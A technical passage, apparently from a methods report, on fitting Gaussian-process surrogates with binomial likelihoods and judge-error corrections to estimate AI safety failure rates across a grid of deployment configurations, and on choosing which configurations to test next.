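*EzGP* (Xiao, Mandal and colleagues, 2022) describes a different weakness of product kernels. If one factor's correlation is close to zero, the whole product is too. A surrogate that estimates a near-zero correlation between English and Yoruba would therefore make almost no use of English runs when predicting Yoruba results, even for the same model and scaffold. EzGP instead starts with a base process common to all cells and adds an adjustment for each factor, so results from one cell still help predict results from others that share its model.

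Pairwise terms become more useful as the grid grows. In the twenty-cell grid, each combination of model and scaffold appears in only one cell, so hiding that cell removes all the data on their interaction. Each combination appears in 360 cells of the 7,200-cell grid, and a run in any of them helps to estimate the interaction.

### Published comparisons

Deng and Wu compared product and additive kernels on simulations of a beam, a borehole, a circuit and a piston, and on an embankment model and a materials data set. Product kernels usually had lower errors, except on the materials data, which resembles a configuration grid because it crosses three unordered factors with 10, 2 and 12 levels. They fitted each kernel to 200 of the 223 compounds in that data set, predicted the other 23, and repeated this ten times. The table gives average relative errors for three measures of stiffness.

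| Property | Best product kernel | Best additive kernel | Kernel chosen by BIC | Kernel chosen by leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus | 0.314 | 0.263 | 0.314 | 0.372 |
| Shear modulus | 0.442 | 0.418 | 0.465 | 0.437 |
| Young's modulus | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.475 | 0.435 |

The advantage of additive kernels is small, because all three gaps are smaller than the variation between repeats. Deng and Wu attribute this advantage to the 12-level factor, which had almost no effect. An additive kernel can remove such a factor by setting one weight to zero, whereas a product kernel has to estimate correlations close to 1 between all its levels. Temperature might also have almost no effect in a safety grid.

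The last two columns show how well an analyst would have done without knowing the best kernel in advance. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a good fit and penalizes each parameter. The leave-one-out method scores how probable each result is given the others. Across the first four simulations, leave-one-out typically chose a kernel ranked in the top 22 to 28% of 18 candidates. BIC was less consistent, ranging from the top 11% to the top 39%.

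These comparisons are only a rough guide for safety evaluations. The simulators return the same output every time, and the materials test used 90% of the available compounds, while an evaluator may be able to run only 5% of a grid. Carpintero Perez and colleagues also warn that kernel rankings depend on details of the fitting software, such as the number of starting points, and that few papers publish their code.

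### When the kernel itself is uncertain

Treating the most probable kernel parameters as known leaves out part of the uncertainty. Riis and colleagues show that with little data, the plausible values can form two separate clusters. Most software reports a fit from only one of them.

Full Bayesian averaging draws $M$ sets of parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ in proportion to their posterior probability and combines the predictions. If set $i$ gives a mean $\mu_i(x)$ and a variance $s_i^2(x)$, the combined variance is

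$$\bar s^2(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i^2(x)+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_i(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2$$

where $\bar\mu(x)$ is the average of the means. The second sum adds the disagreement between the fits.

In the four-cell example, suppose the analyst initially considers correlations of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 per differing factor equally likely. The two observed results lie 2.5 logits apart, which would be surprising if cells were very similar, so the posterior probabilities of the three correlations become 63%, 35% and 2%. Averaging over the correlations with these weights gives cell 01 an interval of about 3% to 46%, compared with 7% to 27% if the analyst assumes 0.9.

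So even two runs can be evidence against a high correlation, but only because this calculation fixes the prior variance at 1. If the variance could also be 4, the large gap would be less surprising. The results are still about a third as probable under a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 4 as under a correlation of 0.2 and a variance of 1.

Averaging matters especially for latent kernels, which have many positions to estimate. *Fully Bayesian inference for latent variable Gaussian process models* (Yerramilli, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) compared averaging with the usual method on engineering and materials problems. Averaging substantially improved the intervals in every example. It often made predictions more accurate and never made them much worse. Earlier studies had found mixed benefits for purely numerical inputs.

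Their prior draws each coordinate of each level from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(L\gamma)$, where $L$ is the number of levels and $\gamma$ is estimated along with the positions. This pulls the levels together unless the runs separate them. For their two-dimensional kernel, which halves the squared distance in the exponent, the prior average correlation between two levels works out to

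$$\frac{1}{1+2/(L\gamma)}$$

With six levels, this is 0.75 at $\gamma=1$ and 0.38 at $\gamma=0.2$. An analyst who favors large $\gamma$ therefore assumes that untested scaffolds resemble tested ones, which makes the intervals narrower. A prior that also gives substantial probability to low correlations is safer.

### A default for each factor

For a grid like the 7,200-cell one, a reasonable starting point is the kernel with pairwise interactions, averaged over its parameters. We would give each factor its own main-effect variance and all 15 pairwise interactions a single shared variance. With the overall and cell-specific terms, that makes nine parameters. The choices below add seven, for a total of 16, while unrestricted kernels would need 41 correlations for the four unordered factors alone. The table sets the correlation between unrelated levels to zero because $\sigma_0^2$ already covers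 what all cells have in common.

| Factor | Default | Extra parameters | When to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Distance kernel | 1 | If results jump between neighbouring values |
| Quantization | Ordered kernel for one series of formats | 2 for three levels | Give other methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, their own levels outside the order |
| Model | Shared correlation, set to zero | 0 | Use a latent kernel once there are about ten models with many settings in common |
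| Scaffold | Group kernel, based on what internal calls can see | 1 | Use a shared correlation if nobody has inspected the internal prompts |
| Language | Group kernel, based on training data, with English separate | 1 | Regroup if the tested models show a different pattern |
| System prompt | Text kernel with a cap below 1 | 2 | Treat prompts as unordered labels if text distance does not predict results |

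## Modelling pass-or-fail results and their noise

The kernel describes how the true failure rates of different cells are related. The surrogate also needs a likelihood, a formula for the probability of the observed results given the true rates. The four-cell example used normal errors with the same variance in every run, which describes failure counts poorly.

### How noisy a count is

If a run has $n$ independent trials and each fails with probability $p$, the number of failures $Y$ has a binomial distribution:

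$$P(Y=y)=\binom{n}{y}\,p^{y}(1-p)^{n-y}$$

The observed rate $Y/n$ then has variance $p(1-p)/n$, so the noise depends on both the failure rate and the number of trials. The table shows this for runs of 300 trials.

| True failure rate | Standard error of the observed rate | Standard error of its logit | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 points | 0.58 | 5% |
| 10% | 1.7 points | 0.19 | Practically zero |
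| 50% | 2.9 points | 0.12 | Practically zero |

Assuming constant noise is therefore wrong on either scale, because it overstates the noise in the safest cells when the model is fitted to raw rates and understates it there when the model is fitted to logits. A GP on raw rates can also give intervals that include impossible values. For example, an estimate of 2% with a standard error of 3 points has an interval from −4% to 8%.

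Binois and colleagues account for unequal noise by replacing $\sigma^2 I$ with a diagonal matrix whose entries are $r(x_i)/n_i$, where $r(x)$ is the noise variance of a single trial in cell $x$. Entering one average per run gives exactly the same predictions as entering every trial separately. With 100 runs of 300 trials, the computer therefore inverts a $100 \times 100$ matrix instead of a $30{,}000 \times 30{,}000$ one.

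The variance $r(x)$ depends on the failure rate, which is unknown. Substituting the observed rate gives a variance of zero for any run without failures, and the surrogate then predicts a failure rate of exactly zero for that cell, with no uncertainty.

### Transformed rates

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they map a disease from the number of people who test positive in each village. A common shortcut is the empirical logit, which adds half a case to each side:

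$$Y^{*}=\ln\frac{Y+0.5}{n-Y+0.5}$$

This is always finite, so the analyst can pass it to an ordinary GP. *Geostatistical analysis of binomial data* (Stanton and Diggle, 2013) tested this shortcut on simulated surveys and found that it performed worse with fewer people per village and, to a lesser extent, with rates far from 50%. *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the safe range as at least 100 people per village and a rate between 10% and 90%.

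The twenty-cell scaffold grid falls inside this range, with about 2,600 trials per cell and failure rates from 15% to 45%. Many safety results fall outside it because developers usually release models that fail less than 10% of the time on ordinary harmful requests.

### A binomial likelihood

The alternative is to model the counts directly. The GP describes the unobserved logit $f(x)$, and each count follows a binomial distribution with the corresponding failure rate. *Model-Based Geostatistics for Prevalence Mapping in Low-Resource Settings* (Diggle and Giorgi, 2015) calls this the standard model for disease surveys. One of its examples resembles the problem of deciding which configurations to block. An African treatment program takes precautions wherever more than 20% of people carry a particular eye worm, because the drug it distributes can harm heavily infected people. The fitted model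 gives the probability that each area exceeds 20%, but large areas remained too uncertain to classify as above or below that threshold.

The posterior no longer has an exact formula, so the software has to approximate it. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable values $\hat{\mathbf f}$ and fits a normal distribution around them. *Nested Expectation Propagation for Gaussian Process Classification with a Multinomial Probit Likelihood* (2012) gives it as

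$$\mathbf f\mid\text{data}\;\approx\;\mathcal N\!\left(\hat{\mathbf f},\,(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}\right)$$

where $W$ measures how sharply the likelihood curves at the peak. For binomial counts, $W$ is diagonal with entries $n_i\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$. The inverse of each entry is the noise variance from the four-cell example, except that it uses the fitted rate $\hat p_i$ instead of the observed one. The fitted rate is never exactly zero, so a run without failures causes no trouble.

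Variational methods instead search for the normal distribution $q$ that is closest to the true posterior, by maximizing

$$\mathbb E_q[\ln P(\text{data}\mid\mathbf f)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\text{prior})$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the counts and the second penalizes distance from the prior. Expectation propagation, another method, replaces each run's likelihood with a normal curve and adjusts these curves in turn until they are consistent. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, recommend it almost always, unless computing time is very short. Their tests had a single pass or fail at each input, where the likelihood is least like a normal curve, so the choice of method should matter less for runs of many trials.

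Diggle and Giorgi point out that some fast software gives accurate results for each cell but not for all cells jointly. Accurate results for each cell are enough for a table of failure rates, but estimating the worst cell requires random draws of the whole grid.

### No failures in 50 trials or in 500

If testers find no failures in a cell, the observed failure rate is 0% whether they ran 50 trials or 500, but 500 trials are much stronger evidence that the true rate is low. We use the prior from the four-cell example, with mean −2 and variance 1, and consider an untested neighbour whose correlation with the tested cell is 0.6.

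For 50 trials, the logarithm of the posterior for the tested cell is, apart from a constant,

$$-\tfrac12(f+2)^2-50\ln(1+e^{f})$$

This peaks at $f=-3.49$ and its curvature there is 2.44, so the Laplace approximation has a variance of $1/2.44=0.41$. The exact posterior, calculated numerically, has a mean of −3.60 and a variance of 0.42. For 500 trials, the exact mean is −5.17 and the variance is 0.26.

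If the tested cell's posterior has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the neighbour's has mean $-2+0.6(\mu+2)$ and variance $0.64+0.36v$. The table compares this with the empirical logit, using its usual variance estimate, $1/(Y+0.5)+1/(n-Y+0.5)$.

| Failures | Likelihood | Estimate for tested cell | Estimate for neighbour | 95% interval for neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run yet | None | 12% | 12% | 2% to 49% |
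| 0 of 50 | Binomial | 2.7% | 4.9% | 0.9% to 23% |
| 0 of 500 | Binomial | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% to 10% |
| 0 of 50 | Empirical logit | 5.4% | 7.4% | 1.3% to 34% |
| 0 of 500 | Empirical logit | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.8% to 24% |

With a binomial likelihood, the longer run lowers the neighbour's upper limit from 23% to 10%. With a correlation of 0.9, the two limits would be about 12% and 3%. A GP fitted to raw rates with constant noise would give the neighbour the same estimate and interval for either run.

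The empirical logit distinguishes the two runs but loses most of the information in the longer one. Its variance is about 2 for both, because the term $1/(0.5)$ dominates the formula. Applying it to 500 trials therefore leads to about the same conclusion as applying the binomial model to 50.

Even with 500 trials in the tested cell, the neighbour's posterior variance is 0.73. Of this, 0.64 comes from the imperfect correlation between the cells, and more trials there cannot reduce that part.

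### Repeated answers and extra variation

The binomial formula assumes that the 500 trials are independent, which is probably false if testers collected ten answers to each of 50 items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, to each model's success rates on the individual problems. For every model, the fitted distribution had most of its weight near 0 and 1, meaning that the model solved most problems nearly always or nearly never. Repeating an item therefore gives little new information about the average over all items.

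A beta-binomial distribution describes counts like these. It first draws a failure rate from a beta distribution with mean $\phi$ and scale $\psi$, then draws the count with that rate:

$$P(Y=y)=\binom{n}{y}\,\frac{B\bigl(\phi\psi+y,\;(1-\phi)\psi+n-y\bigr)}{B\bigl(\phi\psi,\;(1-\phi)\psi\bigr)}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function. A large $\psi$ means that the rate hardly varies, which brings back the ordinary binomial. The variance of the observed rate is

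$$\frac{\phi(1-\phi)}{n}\left(1+\frac{n-1}{\psi+1}\right)$$

With ten answers per item and a scale of 0.5 for the variation between items, the factor in brackets is 7, so the 500 trials estimate the average about as precisely as 71 trials that each used a different item.

The same formula can describe rates that shift between whole runs, for example because a provider has changed how it serves the model. With a mean rate of 10% and a scale of 100, a run of 300 trials has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points instead of 1.7, and adding trials to that run cannot bring it below about 3.0.

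Diggle and Giorgi handle extra variation by adding an independent normal term to each location's logit. *Geostatistical methods for disease mapping and visualization* (2018) explains that this term can represent random differences within a location, real variation too fine for the survey to resolve, or both. On a configuration grid, a lasting difference specific to one cell is part of the result being estimated, and the default kernel already includes it as $\delta^2$, whereas a shift that affects only one run is noise. Testers can separate the two only by running some cells more than once.

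### Temperature and random seeds

In Larsen's experiment, first posted in December 2025, four small models each answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once across the 20 settings. The table gives the share that changed among the five seeds at each temperature, and the share that changed anywhere in the 20 settings.

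| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, which Larsen suggests may be because hotter sampling produces less coherent answers that don't engage with the request. A surrogate should therefore not require the failure rate to rise with temperature, and the distance kernel for temperature does not impose this.

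These label changes sound worse for a surrogate than they are. If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ each time, the variance of a single trial splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{chance in the answers}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of }p_i}_{\text{differences between prompts}}$$

Wang calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. The label changes put an upper bound on prediction noise, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is never more than 0.27 times the probability that five attempts give mixed results. Repeating the whole test on Llama would change the failure rate with a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 points at temperature 1.0 and about 0.4 points at temperature 0. If anything short of a full refusal counts as a failure, Llama's failure rate is about 21%, and the binomial standard error for 876 new prompts is 1.4 points.

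The binomial likelihood therefore suits an evaluator who wants the failure rate on all prompts of this kind. It overstates the noise if the evaluator wants the rate on only these 876 prompts. In that case, the remaining noise also depends on temperature and can't be inferred from the failure rate alone, since labels changed most often at high temperatures even though compliance was lowest at 1.0.

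How the evaluator turns labels into pass or fail also affects how often results change. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts had labels that changed among refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Counting partial compliance as unsafe lowered this to 17.8%, and counting it as safe lowered it to 11.4%. When the judge gives a numerical score, it may be better to model that score directly. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) found that cutting a continuous measurement into two classes made disease maps less accurate, especially when the cutoff was far from the average, as safety thresholds often are.

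### Errors by the judge

More trials reduce sampling noise but not the judge's errors. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges agreed on 89.1% of them, but one labelled 13.0% of responses as less than a full refusal and the other labelled 19.6% that way. Sampling noise cannot explain this gap, because both judges labelled the same responses.

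Let $s$ be the share of unsafe responses that the judge marks unsafe, and $u$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks unsafe. The rate that testers see is then

$$q(x)=s\,p(x)+u\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)$$

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared its judge's labels with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so $s$ is about 98% and $u$ about 14%. With this judge, a cell with a true failure rate of 0% appears to fail 14% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% appears to fail 18%.

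If $s$ and $u$ are the same in every cell, the ranking of the cells does not change, but the measured differences between them are the true differences multiplied by $s-u$, here 0.85. The analyst can use $q(x)$ instead of $p(x)$ in the binomial likelihood, and people need to label only enough responses to estimate $s$ and $u$. If the judge's error rates differ between cells, those differences look like interactions between deployment settings.

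Such differences are likely. When Larsen's Claude judge labeled pairs of byte-identical responses, it contradicted itself on 0.4% of pairs from Llama and 3.6% from Qwen 2.5. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests.

Asking the judge several times helps less than it seems to. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, show that repeated judgments of the same item are correlated, so treating them as independent gives biased estimates and unreliable intervals. With a beta-binomial model, their nominal 95% intervals for the overall rate contained the true value 90% of the time in one test. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found that adding different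 judges to a panel also has limits, since the error of the majority vote stayed about the same as the panel grew, although a binomial model predicted a steady fall.

Evaluators could use a method from disease mapping to handle judge errors that vary across the grid. Diggle and Giorgi combined an unbiased survey of 1,430 people in Kenyan communities with a survey of 4,852 school pupils, which was easier to carry out but missed children too ill to attend. They used one GP for the true malaria rate and a second for the bias of the school survey. Evaluators could treat human labels as the unbiased survey and the judge's labels as the biased one. They would need human labels from cells spread across the grid, because they could not learn how the bias varies from a single model or language.

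### Attributed Accuracy Assay

Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi fitted a GP to pass-or-fail results on a grid several years before evaluators of language models did. Their method, Attributed Accuracy Assay, estimates an image classifier's accuracy for every combination of image attributes (*Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations*, 2021). They tested two animal classifiers on a grid of 320 cells, which crossed ten animals with five kinds of background that could each be present or absent. The grid for two gender classifiers crossed 12 yes-or-no attributes of faces, such as glasses or a hat, making 4,096 cells.

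The method gives each cell a beta distribution for its accuracy and uses two GPs to share information between cells. The first, $f$, determines the mean, and the second, $g$, determines the scale:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}},\qquad \psi(x)=\ln\bigl(1+e^{g(x)}\bigr)$$

The counts have a beta-binomial likelihood, and a variational method fits both processes. A larger scale means a narrower distribution, so Piratla and colleagues expected better-tested cells to have larger scales.

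That did not happen in a demonstration with ten cells. Four cells had 20 observations each and six had one, but all ten received scales between 10.3 and 11.9. This is because the beta-binomial probability of a success in a single trial is $\phi$ whatever the scale, so the cells with one observation contain no information about $\psi$ and take their values from their neighbours. The plain version's uncertainty was also a poor guide for choosing new images to label, and in many cases did worse than a method that treated every cell independently.

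Piratla and colleagues made two corrections. First, they added a term to the likelihood that ties each cell's scale to its share of the observations. In the demonstration, the scales for cells with one observation then fell to about 1.5, while those for cells with 20 stayed near 10. Second, they pooled data, so that a cell with fewer than five observations also used data from its three nearest neighbours. Pooling cut the mean squared error in the demonstration from 1.06 to 0.32 but slightly increased the bias.

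The first repair imposes a scale that reflects how many images each cell has, but a beta-binomial scale should measure how much the rate varies. A binomial GP already accounts for the number of trials, as the comparison of 50 and 500 trials showed. Piratla and colleagues argue that such a model fails to account for these numbers, but their version also learned its kernel from sparse data, which may have caused part of the difficulty.

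The table gives the average squared error over cells, with 2,000 labeled images per task. The constant method predicts the same overall accuracy for every cell.

| Classifier | Constant | Independent cells | Binomial GP | Two GPs, plain | Two GPs, both repairs | Reduction from independent cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, small training set | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 33% |
| Animals, large training set | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 35% |
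| Gender, trained on IMDB | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 13% |
| Gender, trained on CelebA | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 9% |

The paper's introduction claims an average reduction of 80% in this error compared with existing methods, but the table shows a reduction of 9% to 35% compared with independent cells. The constant prediction, which needs no model, beat independent cells in three of the four tasks and the repaired method in one.

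The repaired method did better on the 50 cells with the lowest true accuracy, where safety evaluators would most want it to, reducing the error by 23% to 54% compared with independent cells. However, when Piratla and colleagues weighted cells by how often they occur, the constant prediction beat the repaired method in all four tasks, because a few common cells dominated the average. A surrogate can therefore be worthwhile for finding dangerous configurations even when it is useless for estimating the average over expected use.

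The errors were also large in absolute terms. If the table shows squared errors multiplied by 100, as their size suggests, the repaired method was typically wrong by 12 to 22 percentage points. Part of this error comes from noise in the reference values. The researchers scored only cells with at least five images, which left 176 of the 320 animal cells and 398 of the 4,096 face cells. An accuracy of 80% measured on five images has a standard error of 18 points. The comparisons measure only the error of the estimates, so they don't show whether the repaired method's intervals contain the true accuracy as often as they should.

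Piratla and colleagues could not obtain more images of rare combinations, but evaluators of language models can run any deployable cell and choose its number of trials. No tested cell therefore needs to depend on a single observation, which makes a second GP for the scale unnecessary in most cases. For the 7,200-cell grid, we would combine the default kernel with a binomial likelihood that includes the judge's error rates. We would add a single beta-binomial scale for the whole grid only if repeated runs differ by more than the binomial formula predicts. *ProEval* instead uses Gaussian noise for binary scores, which is simpler but least accurate for cells with very few failures. With any likelihood, the analyst should compare the surrogate with a constant prediction and with a model that treats cells as independent, since both were hard to beat on these image grids.

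## Choosing which configuration to run next

The best acquisition rule for picking the next run depends on the target. No rule works well without a sound first batch of runs, which testers must choose before they have any results.

### The first batch

If the first batch omits a level, predictions for that level come entirely from the prior and the correlations that the kernel assumes. Six runs are enough to include every level of the 7,200-cell grid, because the factor with the most levels, the system prompt, has six. But six runs give little information about interactions, because they can include at most 90 of the grid's 301 pairs of levels, such as one model with one scaffold.

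Fractional factorial designs cover pairs of factor levels efficiently by running a planned fraction of all combinations. Many use an orthogonal array, a table of runs in which, for any two factors, every pair of levels appears equally often. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, give a nine-run array for four three-level factors, which have 81 combinations. *On the construction of nested space-filling designs* (2014) uses a 16-run array for three two-level and three four-level factors, which have 512 combinations.

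Exact balance is impractical for the 7,200-cell grid. The number of runs would have to be divisible by 25 (for models and languages), 16 (scaffolds and temperatures) and 18 (system prompts and quantizations), so the smallest possible array has 3,600 runs. Covering every pair at least once takes only 30:

1. Take the 25-run orthogonal array for six five-level factors.
2. Where a factor has only three or four levels, replace the surplus ones with levels it does have.
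3. Add five runs with the sixth system prompt that together include every level of the other factors.

Space-filling designs pursue a similar goal using the distance between cells. On an unordered grid, this can be the number of factors in which two cells differ. A maximin design maximizes the distance between the two closest runs. A minimax design minimizes the largest distance from any cell to its nearest run. Deng and colleagues review theory showing that a surrogate's largest possible error shrinks as this largest distance shrinks, but the theory takes the kernel as given.

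Spreading the initial runs too widely is harmful when testers also have to estimate the kernel. Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018), in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, started with eight runs of a two-input function and added 56 more wherever the variance was largest. In 1,000 repetitions, maximin starts led to much larger errors than random starts, even after all 64 runs. A widely spread batch has no close pairs, so the surrogate tends to overestimate how far correlations reach, and the later runs reinforce the mistake. With six inputs, maximin designs estimated the correlation range better than random ones, but designs with deliberately varied distances between runs did better still.

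The 30-run batch has the same weakness, because no two of its first 25 runs differ in only one factor. Testers can fix this by choosing five of the 30 cells and running six neighbours of each, with each neighbour changing a different factor. This adds 30 runs and at least 30 close pairs. Zhang and colleagues mention an old rule of thumb from geostatistics, which is to have at least thirty pairs at a given distance.

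The resulting 60 runs are a quarter of a 240-run budget. *Global Fitting of the Response Surface via Estimating Multiple Contours* (2019) cites a recommendation to use 25 to 35% of the budget for the first batch when finding where a simulator crosses a limit. According to the paper, a smaller batch can produce a very inaccurate surrogate, while a larger one leaves fewer runs to choose adaptively. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, varied the size of the first batch within a total of 750 pass-or-fail responses. Their best rules performed best with small first batches, but only slightly worse with batches of up to 250.

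### Rules for reducing uncertainty

The simplest rule runs the cell with the largest posterior variance $s^2(x)$. It suits a table of failure rates in which no entry should be very uncertain, but it ignores how much a run would improve the estimates for other cells. To take that into account, the analyst needs the posterior covariance between cells:

$$c(x,x')=k(x,x')-\mathbf k(x)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf k(x')$$

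Cohn's criterion is the drop in total variance over the grid that a run in cell $x$ would cause:

$$\sum_{x'\in G}\frac{c(x',x)^2}{s^2(x)+\sigma^2}$$

It serves the average accuracy of the whole table, and Sauer and colleagues consider it more powerful than the largest-variance rule.

In the four-cell example, testers have run 00 and 11. The posterior variance is 0.507 for each untested cell and 0.090 for each tested one, for a total of 1.19. Cell 01 has a posterior covariance of −0.133 with cell 10 and 0.041 with each tested cell, so running it would lower the total by

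$$\frac{0.507^2+0.133^2+2\times0.041^2}{0.507+0.1}=0.46$$

Repeating 00 or 11 would lower it by only 0.06.

These variances are on the logit scale, which may give too much weight to cells with low failure rates. A standard deviation of 0.7 logits is about 0.7 percentage points at a failure rate of 1%, but 15 points at 30%. To measure accuracy in percentage points, the analyst can multiply each $c(x',x)$ by $\hat p(x')(1-\hat p(x'))$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated failure rate. This factor converts a small change in the logit into a change in the rate.

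When the target is the average weighted by expected use, the analyst needs the variance of one number instead of a total over cells. Choosing runs to reduce it is called Bayesian quadrature, since the same method estimates integrals. With usage weights $w$, a run in cell $x$ lowers the variance of the weighted average by approximately

$$\frac{\left(\sum_{x'\in G}w(x')\,\hat p(x')\,(1-\hat p(x'))\,c(x',x)\right)^2}{s^2(x)+\sigma^2}$$

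Suppose 85% of use is in cell 00 and 5% is in each of the others. Repeating 00 then cuts this variance by 39%, while running an untested cell cuts it by 13%. A tester who wants the average should therefore repeat 00, even though the other two rules rank it last.

### Rules for finding cells above a limit

An evaluator deciding which configurations to block doesn't need precise estimates for cells that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The straddle rule looks for cells that are both uncertain and close to the limit $\lambda$:

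$$-\left|\mu(x)-\operatorname{logit}(\lambda)\right|+1.96\,s(x)$$

A positive score means that the limit lies inside the cell's 95% interval, so the cell is still undecided. With a limit of 20%, whose logit is −1.39, the score is 0.99 for the untested cells 01 and 10, −0.11 for cell 11 and −0.87 for cell 00.

Stepwise uncertainty reduction considers the whole grid. If the analyst classifies every cell by its estimate, the expected number of cells on the wrong side is

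$$\sum_{x\in G}\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\left|\mu(x)-\operatorname{logit}(\lambda)\right|}{s(x)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The rule picks the run that should lower this number most. In the example it is 0.58, and running 01 should lower it to 0.40. A related method, *Truncated Variance Reduction* (2016), sorts cells into above, below and undecided, and reduces the variance of the undecided ones only.

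For the worst cell, a common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a cell might exceed the highest current estimate $\mu_{\max}$:

$$s(x)\left[u\,\Phi(u)+\phi(u)\right],\qquad u=\frac{\mu(x)-\mu_{\max}}{s(x)}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The formula comes from work on noise-free simulators and can mislead when results are noisy. In the example it gives 0.12 for repeating cell 11, which already has the highest estimate, and 0.02 for an untested cell. It counts all the remaining uncertainty about cell 11 as possible improvement, although another run there would almost certainly leave it the worst cell. A better version calculates how much each run should raise the highest estimate. That is about 0.007 logits for an untested cell and practically zero for cell 11.

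The table compares the rules on the four cells.

| Rule | Run 01 or 10 | Repeat 11 | Repeat 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Drop in total variance | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Drop in variance of weighted average | 13% | 5% | 39% |
| Straddle | 0.99 | −0.11 | −0.87 |
| Drop in expected misclassified cells | 0.17 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| Expected improvement | 0.02 | 0.12 | Practically zero |

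### Look-ahead rules for pass-or-fail outcomes

The posterior after a pass-or-fail trial has no exact formula, but Letham and colleagues found one for the quantity that matters here, the probability that a cell is below the limit. They model the failure rate as $\Phi(f)$ instead of using the logit. For a planned trial in cell $x$ and any other cell $q$, let

$$a=\frac{\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+s^2(x)}},\qquad b=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)-\mu(q)}{s(q)}$$

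Here $\Phi(a)$ is the predicted chance that the trial fails, and $\Phi(b)$ is the current probability that $q$ is below the limit. Let $B$ be the probability that two standard normal variables fall below $a$ and $b$ respectively, when their correlation is $-c(q,x)/\bigl(s(q)\sqrt{1+s^2(x)}\bigr)$. After the trial, the probability that $q$ is below the limit becomes

$$\frac{B}{\Phi(a)}\ \text{ after a failure},\qquad \frac{\Phi(b)-B}{1-\Phi(a)}\ \text{ after a pass}$$

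The expected effect of the trial is the average of the effects in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. Letham and colleagues used this to build local rules, which consider only the effect on the cell being tested, and global rules, which add up the effects everywhere. One global rule maximizes the information gained about which side of the limit each point is on. Another maximizes the expected change in the estimated size of the region below the limit.

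They compared these rules with the straddle rule and with quasi-random sampling, which spreads trials evenly without using the results. On a test function with two inputs, every rule aimed at the limit beat quasi-random sampling, and the straddle rule was among the best. On functions with six and eight inputs, the local information rule did substantially worse than quasi-random sampling, and the straddle rule also did worse with eight inputs. The two global rules above were consistently good. Simulations based on 1,000 responses from a real vision experiment gave similar results.

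The weaker rules failed because they kept sampling the edges of the input space, where uncertainty is highest. With six inputs, 99% of the local information rule's samples were near an edge, compared with 47% for quasi-random sampling. Single trials were too noisy to reduce that uncertainty, so the rule kept choosing points near the edges.

A configuration grid should suffer less from this problem because unordered factors have no edges and a run of 95 trials has about a tenth of the standard error of a single trial. But a local rule may still favor cells for which few similar cells have been tested. A global rule is the safer default, and it takes little computation on 7,200 cells. When each run has many trials, the analyst can use stepwise uncertainty reduction, treating the noise as approximately normal and setting its variance from the estimated failure rate.

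Letham and colleagues also tested two general rules that reduce uncertainty everywhere, regardless of the limit. With many inputs, both did worse than quasi-random sampling. Letham and colleagues recommend including a random or quasi-random baseline in every comparison, which much of the earlier research omitted.

### When adapting is worthwhile

When the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, the posterior variance does not depend on the test results. The largest-variance rule and Cohn's criterion on the logit scale would therefore each choose the same runs whatever the results, so an analyst could list all the runs in advance. Binois and colleagues note that, in this case, choosing runs one at a time can come close to the best design chosen all at once.

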